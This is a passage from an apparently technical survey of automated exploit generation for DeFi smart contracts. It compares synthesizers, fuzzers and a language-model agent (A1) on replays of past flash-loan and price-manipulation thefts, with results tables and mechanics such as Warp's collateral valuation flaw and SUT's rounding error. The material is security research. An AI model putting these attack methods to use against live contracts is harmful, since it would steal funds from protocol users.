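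Chen and colleagues tried Manticore, a symbolic execution tool, on this one function, and it ran out of memory. It failed again after they removed the outer loop and cut the number of tokens to two. Some of Harvest's pricing code also wasn't public, so no tool could have derived exact formulas from its source.

### FlashSyn's loop

FlashSyn doesn't try to understand the code. It calls the contracts on a fork many times and fits simple functions to what happens.

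First the tool samples each action with different amounts and starting states. In the main test it collected up to 2,000 data points per action before searching. For a Harvest deposit, the relevant state is the number of shares in existence, the USDC held in the vault and the USDC the vault has invested.

It then approximates each action's effects. One version of the tool fits polynomials, and the other interpolates from the nearest sampled points. With rounded coefficients, one of the polynomial formulas for the first Harvest swap was

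s₁′ = 0.732·s₁ − 0.237·s₂ − 0.859·v + 27,351,279,

where s₁ and s₂ are the pool's USDC and USDT before the swap, v is the USDT paid in and s₁′ is the USDC left afterward. The formula is rough. It has each additional USDT removing 0.86 USDC from the pool, whereas the attacker's swap returned almost one for one on average.

FlashSyn then lists every action sequence up to a chosen length and discards most of them using three rules. The first rejects two calls in a row to the same function, because one larger call usually does the same thing. The second limits how often a sequence can use any one function. The third rejects a sequence that spends tokens before acquiring them, so a withdrawal from Harvest has to come after a deposit. On average, the first rule removed 57 percent of sequences, the second removed 34 percent of the remainder, and the third removed 65 percent of what was left, leaving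 roughly one in ten.

For each remaining sequence, an optimizer looks for the most profitable amounts, much as in Qin and colleagues' formulation. Qin and colleagues' optimizer needed a starting guess, and nobody could supply a sensible one for every sequence, so Chen and colleagues used a global optimizer, which explores the whole range of amounts. It first searches all the sequences quickly, then spends more effort on the promising ones in later rounds.

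Finally, FlashSyn executes the resulting plans on the fork. If the actual profit differs from the estimate by more than 5 percent, it works backward through the plan, comparing the predicted state with the real one at each step. It adds a data point for every inaccurate step until it reaches one it predicted well. Then it refits the formulas and searches again. In the Harvest case, the polynomial version added 238 data points over seven rounds for the first swap.

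FlashSyn rediscovered the Harvest plan. The version it found with interpolation has the same four steps as the attacker's but different amounts, starting with a swap of 15,192,122 USDT and depositing 45,105,321 USDC. This version made 110,051 USD, or 36 percent of the attacker's profit. The best plan FlashSyn found with polynomials made 59,614 USD. The Harvest attacker chose much more profitable amounts than FlashSyn did, whereas the bZx attackers had chosen theirs badly.

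### Results on 18 cases

The full test had 18 cases. Sixteen were real flash loan attacks on three blockchains from February 2020 to June 2022, which caused losses of over $82.5 million. The other two were fictional contracts from a set of security challenges. When an attacker had repeated the same steps, Chen and colleagues compared the tool's profit with the attacker's profit from a single pass.

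The polynomial version found a profitable attack in 16 of the 18 cases, taking 27 minutes on average. The interpolation version found one in 13 cases, taking 63 minutes on average. Slither, a popular program that checks contract code for known kinds of error, detected none of the 18 flaws, even though the team ran it on the contracts that contained them.

The table gives results for some of the attacks, in dollars except for bZx. The last column shows what the same search found using exact formulas that the researchers wrote by hand.

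| Victim | Attacker's profit | Polynomials | Interpolation | Exact formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bZx (ETH) | 1,194 | 2,392 | 2,302 | code partly closed |
| Harvest, USDC vault | 307,420 | 59,614 | 110,051 | code partly closed |
| Eminence | 1,674,278 | 1,507,174 | none found | 1,606,965 |
| Cheese Bank | 3,270,347 | 1,946,291 | 1,101,547 | 2,816,762 |
| Warp | 1,693,523 | 2,773,345 | none found | 2,645,640 |
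| OneRing | 1,534,752 | 1,814,882 | 1,942,188 | too complicated |
| Yearn | 56,924 | none found | none found | none found |

Chen and colleagues also calculated a normalized profit, which is the tool's profit divided by the attacker's. It averaged 0.945 with polynomials and 0.641 with interpolation. Both averages leave out the two cases that neither version solved. The polynomial average is higher than the typical result because the tool made more than the attacker in three cases (bZx, Warp and OneRing). The average over the other 13 cases that the polynomial version solved is about 0.79.

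Feeding errors back into the data raised the polynomial version's average from 0.717 to 0.945, but made no difference to its result for Harvest's USDC vault.

Warp shows how the tool could outdo a person. Warp was a lending platform that accepted shares in a constant-product pool as collateral. It valued each share by dividing the total value of the pool's tokens by the number of shares. The token prices came from a sound oracle, but a large trade could still raise the valuation by changing how many of each token the pool held. Suppose a pool holds 100 units each of two $1 tokens, worth $200 in total. If a trader swaps 100 units of one token for the other, the pool ends up with 200 units of the first and 50 of the second. At the oracle's prices these are worth $250, so Warp's formula values each share 25 percent higher.

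The real attacker bought pool shares, distorted the pool and borrowed about $7.8 million against the shares. The extended version of *FlashSyn* (Chen, Beillahi and Long, 2022) describes a plan that borrows almost the same amount but distorts the pool more and uses 65,937 shares as collateral instead of 94,349. The attacker never gets the collateral back, so using less of it saves money. This plan made $3.37 million, the tool's best result under any setting. Adding the trades needed to repay the flash loans reduced the profit to $2.92 million, still more than the attacker's $1.69 million.

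The bZx result is less solid. The plan the team checked starts with 112 WBTC and 4,500 ETH and ends with 59 WBTC and 9,009 ETH. The reported profit of 2,438 ETH therefore values each missing WBTC at about 39 ETH, the same hindsight price Qin and colleagues used. Of the 14 real attacks FlashSyn solved, this was the only one for which Chen and colleagues didn't show that the attacker would have enough of the right tokens at the end to repay the loans.

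The exact formulas solved only 7 of the 18 cases, mostly because the researchers could not write formulas for the others. In four cases some of the code was closed, and in another five it was too complicated to summarize, although they allowed more than four hours for each case they attempted. On the seven that worked, FlashSyn's better version made 97 percent as much profit as the exact formulas on average. It made more than they did in two cases, because its simpler formulas let the optimizer get further in the time available.

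The two attacks FlashSyn failed on, Yearn and Inverse Finance, required more precision than its approximations could provide. In the Yearn test, the attacker starts with about $264 million in borrowed tokens and makes $56,924, or 0.02 percent. An estimate off by 0.1 percent could hide that profit.

### What the researchers supplied

In the main test, the researchers gave FlashSyn the functions that the real attacker had called, but not their order or the amounts. The Harvest attack used four functions, which allow only 256 four-step sequences before pruning. The researchers also annotated by hand which parts of the state each function reads and changes, and they excluded borrowing and repaying the flash loan from the task. The input didn't indicate whether a profitable attack existed, but the search space was very small and certain to contain one.

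A companion tool called FlashFind removes part of this help. It starts from the addresses of the contracts the attacker used and selects the functions itself. It drops functions that only report information, require special rights or manage permissions. When a function needs a non-numeric argument, such as an address, FlashFind copies one from an earlier user's transaction. It then runs each function on the fork, records what it reads and writes, and discards any that neither affects the others nor depends on them. FlashFind uses the earlier transactions as a list of valid inputs and doesn't model why anyone chose those inputs.

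Chen and colleagues tested the two tools together on the 14 real attacks that FlashSyn had already solved, and the tools solved 11. In the other three, some functions needed arguments such as lists of strings, and the past transactions contained too many possible values to try. For six of the 11, the tools found profitable plans that included functions the attacker hadn't used. Warp's attacker, for instance, could also have taken the platform's USDT.

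For Harvest's USDC vault, FlashFind proposed 15 functions instead of four, which raises the number of possible four-step sequences from 256 to 50,625. With the larger set, the polynomial version's profit fell from 59,614 to 33,645 USD, and its running time rose from 11 minutes to an hour. People still had to annotate the states, and the list of contracts still came from the attack itself.

Chen and colleagues excluded attacks that depend on social engineering or on reentrancy, in which the attacker calls a contract again before it has finished handling the first call. These exclusions were reasonable for a tool that only combines contract calls. But because the test set left out thefts that required deceiving someone, the 16 out of 18 result can't be used to estimate how many thefts a system without a model of other minds could carry out.

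### FORAY

FlashSyn learns what contracts do by sampling them. *FORAY* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead translates contract code into a small language of financial operations. The language covers transferring, creating, destroying, swapping, borrowing and repaying tokens, and leaves out nearly everything else the code does.

FORAY builds a graph from this translation. Each node is a token that the attacker might hold, and each arrow is an operation that turns one holding into another. Another node, written ε, stands for the tokens of all other participants. Lenders, traders and the protocol's owners share this node, so the graph represents other people only as a source and destination for tokens and does not model their minds.

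A possible attack is then a route through the graph. Wen and colleagues' example is MUMUG, a protocol that lost nearly all its stablecoins in 2022. It sold a token called MU for dollar tokens, at a price it read from an exchange pool. The route is

ε → MU → dollars → MU → ε.

The attacker borrows MU and sells it in the pool for dollars, which lowers the price of MU there. The attacker then buys MU from the protocol at this low price, repays the loan and keeps most of the dollars, about 57,660.

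FORAY calls a route without amounts an attack sketch. To fill in the amounts, it compiles the sketch into constraints. A swap, for instance, has to lower one balance, raise another and obey the pool's pricing rule. The attacker's goal is one more constraint:

final dollar balance − initial dollar balance > 0.

An ordinary constraint solver looks for amounts that satisfy all the constraints. FORAY turns the solution into real contract calls and runs them in a simulated environment. If they don't achieve the goal, it identifies a minimal set of constraints responsible for the failure and avoids that combination in later attempts. It stops at the first plan that works, whereas FlashSyn looks for the largest possible profit.

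Wen and colleagues tested FORAY on 34 attacks from 2022 and 2023 and gave each tool up to three hours per case. FORAY solved 27 and averaged 106 seconds per solved case. ItyFuzz, a profit-seeking fuzzer, solved 11, though six of the cases were of a type it didn't support. Halmos, a symbolic testing tool, solved three and averaged more than two hours on each.

Halmos worked from FORAY's sketches, so the gap between the two tools comes mainly from how they write the constraints. For MUMUG, Halmos generated 2,179 constraints from the full contract code, and FORAY generated 120. The sketches mattered just as much, since FORAY timed out on every case when the team replaced its route-finding with a plain search through all combinations of operations.

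FORAY therefore owes much of its success to its designers' knowledge of finance. They decided which operations mattered and which details of a contract an attacker could ignore. A person must still help specify the goal and the starting state, and supply some of the calls needed to turn a sketch into a working transaction. Newer tools can get some of this knowledge from other sources. In *EvoPoC* (2026), a language model helps draft the plan, and the tool checks whether the plan is feasible.

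All seven of FORAY's failures were attacks that inflated a token's price or exploited a price difference between contracts. Wen and colleagues explain that these attacks usually involve repeated trades, which means more steps and more amounts to solve for.

Repeating calls can be essential to an attack. *Automated Attack Synthesis for Constant Product Market Makers* (2024) presents CPMM-Exploiter, a tool for one narrow type of flaw, in which a token's own code interferes with the reserves of a constant-product pool. The tool finds a sequence of calls that disturbs the pool, then repeats the sequence until the attack is profitable. It reproduced 21 of 23 past attacks of this type, but only 11 when its designers turned off the repetition. FlashSyn's limit on repeated calls greatly reduces the search but would rule out any attack that needs many repetitions.

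### Hindsight

A successful replay proves that a profit was available and that a program with no model of other people could work out how to take it from the information it had. The original attackers had no list of the right functions, and nobody told them which protocol to examine or when. Finding the victim may have been a large part of their work, and the replays mostly skip that step.

The sets of attacks are also small and selective. Wen and colleagues started with DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of reproduced attacks. It had 389 entries at the time and has since grown to 871, according to *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (2026). They considered 200 of the entries and removed cases with closed code, common coding errors and insider thefts, which left 34. FORAY's success rate of 79 percent therefore covers only attacks its designers considered suitable, and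 it would be much lower if the cases excluded from the 200 counted as failures.

The scores of competing tools depend on how researchers run them. In *Automated Attack Synthesis for Constant Product Market Makers*, ItyFuzz did not find the attacks on two tokens, BGLD and ShadowFi, in three 20-minute runs on each. It found both in Wen and colleagues' test. The longer time limit there explains the ShadowFi result, which took 29 minutes, but not the BGLD result, which took less than three. The ranking of the tools does seem consistent across tests. In a later comparison on 11 incidents, *DeFiScreener* (2026) reports nine successes for FORAY, four for ItyFuzz and two for Halmos.

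Tools tuned to past attacks might also do worse on new ones. FlashSyn limits repeated calls because its designers had observed that attacks don't contain repetitions, and they then tested it on attacks from the same period. A better test is to run a tool on protocols with no known attacks, and both tools have found previously unknown flaws this way.

Wen and colleagues checked for false alarms by running FORAY on repaired versions of its 34 victims and on ten popular, audited protocols. It found no attacks, even with six hours for each protocol. This suggests that false alarms are rare, as expected of a tool that executes every plan before reporting it. But the searches timed out, so they don't prove that the protocols were safe.

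Finally, nobody else acts on the fork. The Harvest attack began at 02:53, and by about 03:30 users were discussing their falling balances in the project's chat. The developers then began moving the remaining money out of Curve. FlashSyn's 110,051 USD is the profit from a single pass, which can fit inside one atomic transaction. Taking tens of millions of dollars required repeating the theft, and any repeat in a later transaction would work only if nobody had intervened first.

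## Experiments on past attacks: fuzzers that search for profit

An attack synthesizer models what each contract call does and then solves for a profitable plan. A fuzzer instead runs huge numbers of altered inputs through the real contracts, keeps the promising ones and alters them again. Because it only has to execute the code, it can handle contracts that are too complicated to model with exact formulas. It still needs a rule for deciding which inputs are promising, and for years the usual rule was unrelated to profit.

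### Why code coverage is a poor guide

Fuzzing began as a way to find crashes in ordinary software. A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a few inputs, picks one, changes it at random and runs the program on the result. If the run reaches code that no earlier run reached, the fuzzer keeps the new input and may change it again later. Otherwise it discards the input. The saved inputs gradually exercise more of the program.

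Each input to a smart contract fuzzer has to be a sequence of transactions, because many functions do nothing useful until others have prepared the state. For example, a customer can't withdraw before depositing. *Are We There Yet?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 fuzzers for Ethereum contracts. Most ranked inputs by coverage, by how close they came to reaching new code, or by both. If a function requires a payment of at least 100, payments of 5 and 99 fail at the same line and have the same coverage, but a distance measure ranks the 99 higher.

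Neither measure is closely related to profit. In the toy attack on a lender that reads its price from a pool, an attacker who spends 10 ETH on tokens loses 2.7 ETH, and one who spends 100 ETH gains 33.3 ETH. Both plans run the same instructions, so if a fuzzer guided only by coverage had already tried the first, it would not keep the second, which adds no coverage.

Recognizing success is also harder with contracts. A crash is an obvious sign of a bug, but a contract can keep running normally while an attacker drains its money. Designers of contract fuzzers therefore write checks for particular kinds of flaw, and the checks are often wrong. Wu, Li and colleagues tested fuzzers on 2,000 labeled contracts, 43 of which had an "Ether leak", a flaw that lets anyone withdraw ETH. The four tools that checked for this flaw found between 26 and 38 of the 43 on average, but each raised more false alarms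 than correct ones. One reason was that the tools had no information about what a contract was for, so a fuzzer may report a lottery's intended payouts to ordinary users as a leak.

Researchers still build fuzzers of this kind. *SAEFUZZ* (Yu, Wei and Li, 2026) describes one that reaches 84 percent of a contract's instructions on average. It checks for five types of coding error, but not whether the sender made a profit.

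### Automatic exploits before Verite

Some earlier tools did produce working exploits that could steal funds. *teEther* (Krupp and Rossow, 2018) needed only a general definition of a vulnerable contract and the contract's compiled code. It examined all 38,757 distinct contracts on Ethereum at the time and created working exploits for 815 of them, about 2 percent. It built an exploit for one contract at a time, whereas the toy attack depends on the connection between a pool and a lender.

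*ItyFuzz* (Shou, Tan and Sen, 2023) addresses the time fuzzers spend on long sequences. In its example, users can raise a contract's counter by one at a time, and a bug appears only when the counter reaches a certain number. Older fuzzers replayed the whole sequence from the beginning whenever they tried a new last step. With the number set to 10, Smartian, a leading fuzzer, spent more than 90 percent of its time rerunning steps.

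ItyFuzz avoids this by saving copies of the blockchain's state partway through a sequence, called snapshots, and starting new attempts from them. It can't save every state, so it keeps those in which a transaction has written a new kind of value to a place that the code has read before. It also prioritizes states from which later transactions have come closer to satisfying a comparison in the code. In the counter example, a count of 7 is worth saving because it is closer to 10 than 6 was. ItyFuzz can report that an attacker has gained tokens, but these rules direct the search toward new code.

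Shou and colleagues ran ItyFuzz for up to an hour on each of 42 projects that attackers had already exploited. It produced exploits for 36, in 13.8 seconds on average, and they report no false alarms. They also showed why a search should start from the live state. Nomad Bridge, a service for moving funds between blockchains, lost $190 million in August 2022 because its developers had initialized a contract incorrectly at deployment. ItyFuzz found the flaw in 0.3 seconds on a fork of the real blockchain, but found nothing in the project's test setup, which initialized the contract correctly.

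### How Verite searches

*Midas* (2024) noted that most attacks on live contracts aim to cause financial loss and don't crash anything, and it used fuzzing to look for profitable exploits. *Smart Contract Fuzzing Towards Profitable Vulnerabilities* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Verite, a fuzzer that looks for profit in every part of its search. Verite changes a sequence of actions, runs it on a forked chain and examines where the tokens went. If the flow of tokens looks abnormal, it adjusts the amounts to find out how much profit the sequence can make.

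Most fuzzers change individual function calls, and most of the resulting trades fail. A trader who wants to swap tokens on Uniswap must first authorize the exchange to take them, so the swap fails in a random sequence without that call. Random amounts also usually exceed the trader's balance. Contracts store amounts as numbers of up to 256 binary digits, and if a trader holds 10³⁰ of a token's smallest units, a random number of that length has about a one in 10⁴⁷ chance of being within the balance.

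Kong and colleagues got around this by writing ten complete actions for Verite, based on the documentation of the exchanges Uniswap and DODO and the standard interface for tokens. The actions include transferring tokens, swapping them, adding money to a pool or withdrawing it, and taking a flash loan. The swap action includes the authorization, and its amount is a percentage of the trader's balance, so Verite only has to pick a number between 0 and 100. Verite can combine these actions freely with one another and with any public function of the target contracts.

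After each run, Verite looks for four warning signs:

- The attacker has made a profit.
- A Uniswap pool's recorded reserves no longer match the tokens it actually holds.
- The attacker has received tokens without paying for them.
- The attacker has destroyed other people's tokens without paying.

A sequence can trigger any of the last three signs while losing money. Verite still prioritizes these sequences because a distorted balance often leads to a distorted price, which the attacker may be able to exploit with different amounts.

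To choose the amounts, Verite changes one number x slightly and measures the effect on profit P. The slope is

(P(x + δ) − P(x)) / δ,

where δ is the small change. Verite uses only the sign of the slope, because profit can change so abruptly that the slope's size is a bad guide to how far to move. If the sign is the same as last time, the next step is 3/2 times the previous one. If the sign has changed, Verite has gone past a peak, so it turns around and takes a step one third as long. It also adjusts how many times to repeat a transaction, using smaller steps.

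In the toy attack, suppose the search starts with a purchase of 60 ETH and a first step of 10. Profit is rising, so it tries 70, 85, 107.5 and 141.25. The last is past the best amount, 108.1, so it turns back. Its twelfth step brings it to 108.2. From a start below 25 ETH, it would have moved toward zero. Verite reduces this risk by changing the amounts at random and running the search again from the new starting point. When a transaction fails because an amount breaks a rule, Verite returns to the last amount that worked and tries a smaller step, which lets it find the limit.

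Verite also uses real trades on the fork to calculate profit. It withdraws whatever the attacker has deposited, compares quotes from different exchanges and sells everything for a major currency such as ETH. This avoids a problem with Bartoletti and Zunino's formula, where fixed prices can overvalue tokens that are hard to sell.

### Results on 61 targets

The test set contained 61 projects that attackers had exploited on Ethereum or Binance Smart Chain, with an average loss of about $1.1 million. As in the tests of synthesizers, each fork began one block before the real attack. Kong and colleagues also gave the fuzzers the addresses of the contracts and accounts involved, except those the attacker controlled. Each fuzzer ran five times per target, for up to 12 hours per run on a single processor core, and the results come from the best run.

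Verite made a profit on 29 of the 61 targets, and all of its exploits worked when Kong and colleagues replayed them. The table gives the dollar profits on some of those targets.

| Target | Real attacker | Verite | ItyFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | 40,814,878 | 17,013,205 | none |
| SafeMoon | 8,574,004 | 10,492 | none |
| Zeed | 1,042,285 | 0.03 | none |
| AES | 61,608 | 63,394 | 532 |
| Bamboo | 50,210 | 34,491 | 42 |
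| SUT | 8,034 | 9,714 | false alarm |
| Health | 4,540 | 8,743 | none |
| Bego | 3,235 | 3,237 | 3,230 |
| DFS | 1,458 | 16,700 | none |
| All 29 | 51,927,399 | 18,338,316 | 106,474 |

About 93 percent of Verite's $18.3 million came from a single target, the faulty exchange Uranium. On the other 28 targets, Verite made $1.3 million, compared with $11.1 million for the real attackers. Some targets counted as exploited yielded almost nothing. Verite made three cents from Zeed, where the attacker made over a million dollars, and less than five dollars from each of two other targets.

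Verite did better on individual targets than that comparison suggests. On 17 of the 29, it made at least 98 percent as much as the attacker, and on 12 of those it made more. The difference was less than 10 percent on eight of the 12, and on Bego it was two dollars. Together the 12 brought in about $33,000 more than the real attacks had, with almost half of the extra coming from DFS. In three cases Verite used the attacker's sequence with better amounts, and in the other nine it found a better sequence.

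In SUT, one of the nine, the project sold a token at a fixed price that was too low, and the real attacker bought tokens and sold them elsewhere for more. Verite found a different flaw. The contract calculated the bill by dividing the requested amount by the number of small units in a full token, then multiplying by the price. Contracts discard fractions when they divide, so an order for less than one full token cost nothing. Verite received tokens without paying, which triggered a warning sign. It then searched over amounts and repetitions and found a way to use the flaw to empty the pool. The attack needed neither capital nor a flash loan.

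Verite found the rounding error by trying small numbers and detecting that the tokens were free, whereas a person might have found it by considering what the programmer had forgotten. This is good evidence that a search can find a flaw its builders hadn't described, although they had designed it to treat free tokens as a promising sign.

Kong and colleagues report inconsistent figures for ItyFuzz. They credit it with nine successes in one place and ten in others, and their results for individual targets show ten. They also variously say that Verite made 58, 134 or 172 times as much profit. The 172 is the ratio of total profits, so it depends mostly on Uranium. The 134 matches the average of the ratios for the ten targets that both tools solved, one of which is above 800 because ItyFuzz made only $42 from Bamboo. On those ten targets combined, Verite made about $217,000, roughly twice ItyFuzz's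 total of about $106,000.

ItyFuzz also raised 16 false alarms. Kong and colleagues attribute them to errors in how it estimates token values and to a simulation that sometimes accepts transactions the real blockchain would reject. Shou and colleagues, by contrast, reported 36 successes out of 42 and no false alarms. The two teams used different sets of projects, and Shou and colleagues also included flaws that earn an attacker nothing, such as a way to disable a contract. These differences may explain much of the gap in successes, but the false alarms suggest that ItyFuzz's own tests were too favorable.

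### Which parts mattered, and what defeated Verite

Kong and colleagues removed parts of Verite one at a time. Without the ten ready-made actions, it found a profit on about half as many targets. Without the accounting step, it exploited 13 fewer targets, because it often carried out a profitable attack without detecting the profit. It missed seven targets when it was limited to pursuing sequences that were already profitable, and seven without the search over amounts.

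The versions rank differently by total dollars. The version without ready-made actions still made 92 percent as much money as the full tool, because it solved Uranium. The version without the accounting step missed Uranium and made 4 percent as much.

The full version failed on 32 targets, and Kong and colleagues sorted the failures by cause:

- In 17 cases, a contract demanded something hard to guess, such as a specific number or address, specially encoded data or a certain time.
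- In six, one action depended on the result of another. A staking contract, for example, gives each deposit an identification number, which the depositor has to supply later.
- In the remaining nine, Verite ran out of time or computing power.

They don't attribute any of the failures to not knowing what other people would do. Their proposed remedies are also mechanical, such as solving for the required values or tracing how data moves through the code.

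This supports the claim that finding exploits doesn't require a model of other minds, but the test set, like FlashSyn's, was unlikely to include thefts that began by deceiving someone. The nine failures blamed on computing limits are also less certain than the others, because Kong and colleagues consider those cases solvable in theory but Verite hasn't solved them.

### CPMM-Exploiter: broken rules first, profit second

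Verite looks for profit in many kinds of protocol. CPMM-Exploiter, the tool from *Automated Attack Synthesis for Constant Product Market Makers*, looks only for tokens whose code disturbs a pool's reserves. Its designers studied past attacks of this type and concluded that each broke one of two invariants, which are rules that should always hold:

- Nobody should be able to remove or destroy a pool's tokens without paying the pool.
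- Nobody should be able to obtain the tokens that a pool trades without paying for them.

Suppose a pool holds 20 dollar tokens and 50 units of a new token, so the product is 1,000. A trader puts in 40 dollars. The pool now holds 60 dollars and 16.7 tokens, and the trader has the other 33.3. Ignoring fees, selling them back would return 40 dollars. Now suppose a flaw lets the trader destroy half of the pool's remaining tokens before selling. The product falls to 500, and the same 33.3 tokens sell for 48 dollars, a profit of 8. If the trader could instead get 10 extra tokens for free, selling all 43.3 would return 43.3 dollars, a profit of 3.3.

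CPMM-Exploiter builds its attempts from a grammar, a set of rules for what a sequence of actions may contain. It buys the token, moves tokens back and forth between the attacker and the pool, calls functions that change the state, and sells the token. In a well-made token, the back-and-forth transfers have no net effect. If they leave the pool with fewer tokens or the attacker with more, the tool has found a broken invariant.

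Breaking the invariant doesn't prove that the token is exploitable. Some developers deliberately make a token's supply shrink, including the part in the pool, and add safeguards against abuse. Exchange fees can also exceed what the flaw brings in. The tool therefore repeats the calls that broke the invariant to test whether they can produce a profit.

In defining profit, *Automated Attack Synthesis for Constant Product Market Makers* considers only attacks that fit into one transaction, to exclude interest payments and "other market players". This makes the experiment cleaner, but the tool can't discover an attack that depends on how someone else reacts.

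CPMM-Exploiter reproduced 21 of 23 attacks from the DeFiHackLabs collection, a recall (the share of known attacks a tool finds) of 0.91. On a second set of 124 attacks from February 2023, it reproduced 110, a recall of 0.89. ItyFuzz, the best of five other tools, had a recall of 0.36 on the first set and 0.58 on the second. On the second set, CPMM-Exploiter took 11 seconds on average to find an attack, and ItyFuzz took 410.

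These scores are high, but the test suited the tool because the researchers derived the invariants from past attacks and then chose test cases in which attackers had broken them. A version that ignored the invariants, repeating calls a random number of times and checking only for profit, still found 16 of the 23 attacks. The human insight behind the invariants therefore added five attacks and saved much random searching, but the program could find most of this set without it.

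The experiments also help check Kong and colleagues' results. Seven tokens appear in both sets of individual results, and Verite and CPMM-Exploiter each exploited all seven. Both teams also report that ItyFuzz found the attacks on AES, Upswing and Bamboo but missed the other four.

### Tools from 2026

Later work has added new sources of guidance and new uses for a profit check. For *Capturing Monetarily Exploitable Vulnerability in Smart Contracts via Auditor Knowledge-Learning Fuzzing*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected 441 articles in which human experts explained flaws they had found. Their tool, FAuditor, uses a language-processing model to extract the order of function calls from each article. When it tests a similar contract, it calls the equivalent functions in the same order. For example, if an article describes a deposit, a delegation and a withdrawal, FAuditor can try "save",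 "delegate" and "withdraw" in another contract. It then adjusts these patterns according to which sequences have worked.

FAuditor replaces a single profit function with four checks. It tests whether transferred funds arrive, balances add up, exchange rates stay stable and a fund's value stays stable. Cai and colleagues report 220 previously unknown flaws. But a sudden change in an exchange rate may come from theft or only from a large trade, so failing one of these checks is weaker evidence of an attack than meeting Verite's requirement that the attacker end up with more money.

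Also in 2026, *V2E* used the search for profit to check other tools' warnings. Many of these tools report code that resembles a known flaw even if nobody could reach or exploit it. V2E tries to generate and execute a profitable exploit for each reported flaw. A developer with hundreds of warnings could then start with the flaws that V2E exploited for a profit.

In *Price is Only the Symptom*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of tools that look for manipulated prices and balances. They collected 276 attacks from October 2020 to March 2026, with total losses of $524 million, and tried seven detection methods. The best identified 50.4 percent of the attacks it was tested on. This figure isn't comparable with Verite's 29 of 61, because detectors don't have to produce a working theft. One reason the paper gives for the misses is that the methods relied on attack patterns their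 designers had defined in advance, which also applies to fuzzers with built-in hints.

Attackers still use old patterns, however. In February 2026, somebody exploited the XDK token, whose code removed XDK from a pool without removing a matching share of the pool's other token. This broke the first of CPMM-Exploiter's invariants. The attacker bought XDK with a flash loan, repeated a cycle of transfers that shrank the pool's holdings, and sold the XDK at the inflated price. CPMM-Exploiter, published about two years earlier, has a grammar that generates sequences of the same form.

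### What people supplied

People gave each of these tools more than a blockchain and an instruction to make money. The table lists what they gave it in the tests on past attacks or, for FAuditor, in its search for new flaws.

| Tool | Goal | Building blocks | Hints | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashSyn | the largest profit | functions the real attacker called, with notes on the state each one affects | three rules for discarding sequences | contracts from the real attack |
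| FORAY | a formula, such as a final balance above the initial one | a language of financial operations | a graph of possible token flows | a known victim |
| ItyFuzz | checks for flaws, including lost tokens | the contracts' own functions | rules for which states to save | a known victim |
| Verite | profit after selling everything | ten financial actions and the contracts' own functions | four warning signs | addresses from the real attack |
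| CPMM-Exploiter | more of the pool's other token | a grammar of trades, transfers and state changes | two invariants | a token and its pool |
| FAuditor | four checks on balances and values | the contracts' own functions | call sequences from 441 articles | contracts chosen for testing |

Professional auditors want to supply even more, including their own rules for what a contract should never do. In a survey of 16 auditors by Wu, Li and colleagues, 14 used a fuzzer called Echidna, mainly because it made such rules easy to write. The rules come from people who know what the contract is for. Without these rules, a search for profit misses any flaw that harms users but makes nobody money.

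Most of the table's entries are facts about accounting rather than knowledge about people. They would be just as useful if every other user's beliefs and goals changed while all contracts and balances stayed the same. Tokens obtained for nothing would still be free, a trader would still have to authorize a swap before making it, and a pool whose records didn't match its holdings would still misprice its tokens. On a fork, even the prices at which Verite sells its tokens come from the pools' reserves and formulas.

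The entries on what is worth taking and where to sell it would be less useful. ETH is valuable because other people accept it, but a program would need to know only that they do, not why. Kong and colleagues chose Uniswap and DODO because those exchanges handled more than 75 percent of weekly token trading on Ethereum and 90 percent on Binance Smart Chain. Those shares reflect what traders prefer, but a program could get the same information from public trading volumes.

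The origin of the hints is a better argument that the tools depend on an understanding of incentives. FlashSyn's limit on repeated calls and CPMM-Exploiter's invariants came from studying successful thefts, and FAuditor's call sequences came from experts who look for mistakes professionally. Those attackers and experts may have found the flaws by asking what a hurried developer would overlook, or what a developer wrongly expected users to do. Some tokens, for instance, destroy part of a pool's holdings after each sale because their developers expect a falling price to make more people sell. Someone who understood that worry would know to look for badly written price supports. A fuzzer that counts the pool's tokens benefits from the same insight because other people have already turned it into a rule.

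Experiments that removed the hints weaken this argument. If the hints contained something only an understanding of people could provide, tools without them should find almost nothing. Verite without its ready-made actions still solved about half as many targets as the full version, and CPMM-Exploiter without its invariants solved 16 attacks instead of 21. On these targets, the hints mostly saved computing time. They might be indispensable on harder ones, since nine of Verite's failures occurred because it ran out of time or computing power even with every hint available.

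The accounting step was harder to do without, but it uses the least knowledge of people, since it only sells tokens and counts the proceeds. Every replay kept the original choice of target, which may have involved a judgment about which developers were careless. A program could try to replace that judgment by testing as many contracts as its computing budget allows.

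## Experiments comparing mechanical search with language models

Synthesizers and fuzzers get their knowledge of finance and past attacks from the people who build them. A large language model, a program trained to continue text, might acquire that knowledge from its training text, which includes contract code, audit reports, accounts of past thefts, and a great deal of writing about what people want and how they behave. If such a model finds exploits that mechanical search misses, any of this material could be the reason.

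### A1 and the fuzzers

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) presents A1, an agent that gives a general-purpose language model a contract's address and tools for reading its code and state. The model writes an exploit, which A1 runs on a forked chain. A1 then reports whether the exploit made money and, if not, where it failed. The model has five attempts. It starts with large balances of the main currencies, so it doesn't need a flash loan.

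Six models were each run twice on 36 past incidents, and at least one run succeeded on 26 of them. Twenty-seven of the incidents come from the tests of Verite, the fuzzer that searches for profitable attacks, so the models can be compared with Verite and ItyFuzz on those 27.

| Who solved it | Number | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and ItyFuzz | 7 | AES, Axioma, Bamboo, Bego, BEVO, FAPEN, Melo |
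| A1 but not ItyFuzz | 10 | Bunn, Cellframe, DEPUSDT, Health, RFB, SafeMoon, ShadowFi, SwapOS, Uranium, Zeed |
| ItyFuzz but not A1 | 3 | MBC, Seama, Upswing |
| Neither | 7 | DFS, GSS, HPAY, Olife, PLTD, SUT, Uwerx |

Verite solved all 27 incidents because Gervais and Zhou took them from its published successes, so the set can't contain an exploit that a language model finds and Verite misses. The ten incidents that A1 solved and ItyFuzz missed didn't require a language model, since Verite solved them mechanically. Four of A1's 17 successes made no money, so its lead over ItyFuzz is smaller than it looks. Gervais and Zhou counted those four after checking by hand that they used the real flaw.

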